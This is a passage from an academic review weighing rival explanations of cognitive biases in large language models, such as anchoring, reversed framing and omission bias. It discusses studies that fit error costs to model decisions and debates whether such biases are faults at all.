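Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, think that explanations based on training data and raters are incomplete. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People or models with metacognitive myopia use the information they have quite accurately but do not check where it came from or whether it is valid. Scholten and colleagues derive five symptoms from this: using invalid information, giving weight to mere repetition, neglecting base rates, deciding by frequency, and misreading statistics about groups within groups.

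Their example of repetition concerns three collections of text about military spending, which together contain four arguments for an increase and six against. All four arguments in favour appear in every collection, but only two of the arguments against do, and the other four appear once each. A reader who counted distinct arguments would oppose the increase by six to four, while a model that counted every appearance would favour it by twelve to ten.

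In their view, removing biased documents or hiring better raters would not fix this, because the model would still have no way to discount what it had read. The theory fits anchoring well, since a model that doesn't check where a number came from will use an irrelevant one. But it doesn't explain the progress on belief questions, because it implies that base-rate neglect should have persisted. Its premise also looks too strong for current models, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence affects whether it answers, which is at least a basic form of monitoring.

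### How the accounts do on four results

In the table, "could fit" means that the account explains the result only if an untested assumption is true. "Silent" means that the account gives no reason to expect the result or its opposite.

| Account | Persistent anchoring | Reversed framing | Omission bias after chat tuning | Improving belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMT, indirect claim | Silent | Silent | Conflicts | Silent |
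| EMT, direct claim | Silent | Silent | Could fit | Could fit |
| Copying of text frequencies | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts | Could fit |
| Growing ability | Could fit | Silent | Silent | Fits |
| Imitation of raters | Silent | Silent | Could fit | Silent |
| Overcorrection by tuning | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Silent |
| Resource-rational analysis | Could fit | Silent | Silent | Fits |
| Metacognitive myopia | Fits | Silent | Silent | Conflicts |

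No account explains all four results, and EMT does no better than its rivals. It does not predict anchoring, for the reason already given, or a framing effect, because describing the same outcomes differently does not change how harmful each error is and so should not change the decision threshold. If negative wording signaled danger and so lowered the threshold, EMT would predict a framing effect in the human direction, not a reversal. Only overcorrection predicts the reversal, but Kraishan proposed it after seeing the result, and the result may depend on the items or the scoring.

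Omission bias is the most promising case for the direct claim. If training penalizes a model more for advice that leads someone to do harm than for advice that lets harm happen, the model should learn to recommend inaction. The indirect claim has less support here, because Centaur showed no strong omission bias even though it was tuned on people's choices.

But imitation of raters predicts the same thing if raters blame an adviser more for harmful action than for harmful inaction. The two accounts are then hard to separate even in principle, because the raters' blame is itself the penalty for error. They can be distinguished only when the reward does not come from people. For example, a developer could train two copies of a model on dilemmas with fixed penalties for each kind of harm, reversing the penalties for the second copy. If the lean towards inaction also reversed, the penalties would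 be enough to produce it without any human preference for caution.

Improvement on belief tasks is harder still to use as evidence, since four accounts could explain it. A reward that penalizes all wrong answers equally should favour accurate ones, a more able model should calculate better, a model with more computing power should need fewer shortcuts, and a model trained on more textbooks should recall more of the answers. Researchers can test the textbook explanation by disguising the problems. To separate the effect of penalties from that of ability, they would have to penalize the two possible errors unequally in models of several sizes. The direct claim predicts that models of every size will lean toward the less-penalized error, but that larger models will make fewer mistakes as a result.

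### Choosing the costs afterwards

A critic can object that no result on omission bias could have refuted the direct claim. If chat models had favoured action instead, a defender could have proposed that training penalized missed opportunities. Critics have made the same objection to the theory since it was applied to people.

In McKay and Efferson's model, three quantities can each make someone more likely to avoid the more harmful error: a stronger belief that the danger is present, a larger perceived difference in harm between the two errors, and a stronger belief that the harms differ at all. Infinitely many combinations of the three produce the same behaviour, so there are what McKay and Efferson call "too many free parameters" to infer the underlying belief from behaviour alone.

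A model that makes diagnoses poses the same problem as the fleeing animals described earlier. If it starts to diagnose an illness when the actual probability is 20%, it could be estimating that probability correctly and treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. It could also be overestimating the probability as 50% and treating the two errors as equally bad.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by measuring beliefs separately. They asked four models, counting two settings of GPT-5 separately, for the probability of an illness in one conversation and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer in another. They then found the costs that best fitted each model's decisions. Without further help, the fitted costs and stated probabilities accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions. The costs the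 models reported when asked accounted for only 24% to 60%.

A fitted cost is more than a redescription if it also predicts behaviour in a new situation. The researchers tested this by giving the models the true probability of illness. If the fitted costs were a stable property of each model, they should have predicted which models and illnesses would benefit most from this information, but the predicted and actual benefits had a correlation of −0.26. When the researchers fitted new costs to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Much of that improvement comes from choosing the costs after seeing the decisions, which is the critic's point, but it also suggests that stating a probability changes how a model weighs its options. Predictions made without refitting were better when the prompt specified the costs, with a correlation of 0.56.

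The best reply to the charge is to set the costs before looking for the bias. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* does this in a simulation of evolving decision-makers. When both errors cost the same, cooperative groups of every size evolved without a bias. When misses cost more, individuals and small cooperative groups evolved a bias towards the less costly error, but large groups did not, because they already distinguished real signals from false ones so well that a bias would not have helped them. This result could have contradicted the theory, but it fits the prediction that bias matters less as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov made the same kind of advance prediction for language models when they calculated the reward at which honest answers should survive.

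The reply defends the direct claim, at least where developers know the reward. It is a much weaker defense of the indirect claim, which depends on how much different errors harmed human ancestors, and nobody can measure that. Unless a model's beliefs shift along with its answers, even a successful test of the direct claim supports only the part of EMT that expected utility theory already covers.

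### Whether the biases are faults

All these accounts assume that there is a bias to explain. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) doubts this for several reported biases. Some psychologists argue that their field has a "bias bias", a tendency to see behaviour as irrational when it makes sense on closer inspection. Thorstad applies this argument to three cases in language models: the effect of background knowledge on conditional reasoning, availability bias in extracting drug interactions from text, and anchoring in computer code.

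Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, found that OpenAI's early coding model Codex adjusted its output towards anchors in the prompt. One defence of this behaviour is that users usually include code in a prompt because they want something like it, so following it is a good policy that fails when an experimenter plants misleading code. This resembles the defence of anchoring as a response to a clue, and it does not require one error to be worse than another.

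Thorstad defends some biases but not all. He accepts that the effect is real and undesirable when a model changes its choice between two health programmes because the prompt counts deaths instead of lives saved. His selective defence is more useful than a blanket one because it requires an argument for each bias. EMT also began as a defence of this kind. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, argue that showing a bias exists is not enough to show that it is a flaw.

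If some biases are useful, developers may not want to remove them all. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question two assumptions behind attempts to do so: that biases only do harm, when people often rely on them successfully, and that a model without them would be neutral. In their example, a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. A car biased towards inaction keeps going, but a car without that bias also has to follow some view about which outcome is better.

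Dentella and colleagues consider keeping the biases that work well in practice. They point out that whether a bias works well depends on the situation, and that someone has to decide what counts as working well. Judgments made for one group of users would then shape advice to people almost everywhere.

EMT makes the first of these difficulties precise, because it implies that a fixed bias suits only one ratio of error costs. A model that raises an alarm at any probability above 10% suits a user for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. For a user who minds both errors equally, the same model gives bad advice whenever the probability is between 10% and 50%. Since both users rely on the same model, it is better for the model to report an accurate probability and let each user apply their own costs. The results of Autor and colleagues suggest that this need not make the model perform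 worse for the cautious user.

That solution works when people agree on what the errors are and differ only in how much they mind them. It doesn't settle the case of the car, where people disagree about whether causing a death is worse than allowing one. It also isn't needed for the yes–no bias, because a model that advises against both quitting a job and staying in it doesn't help anyone avoid the error they mind more.
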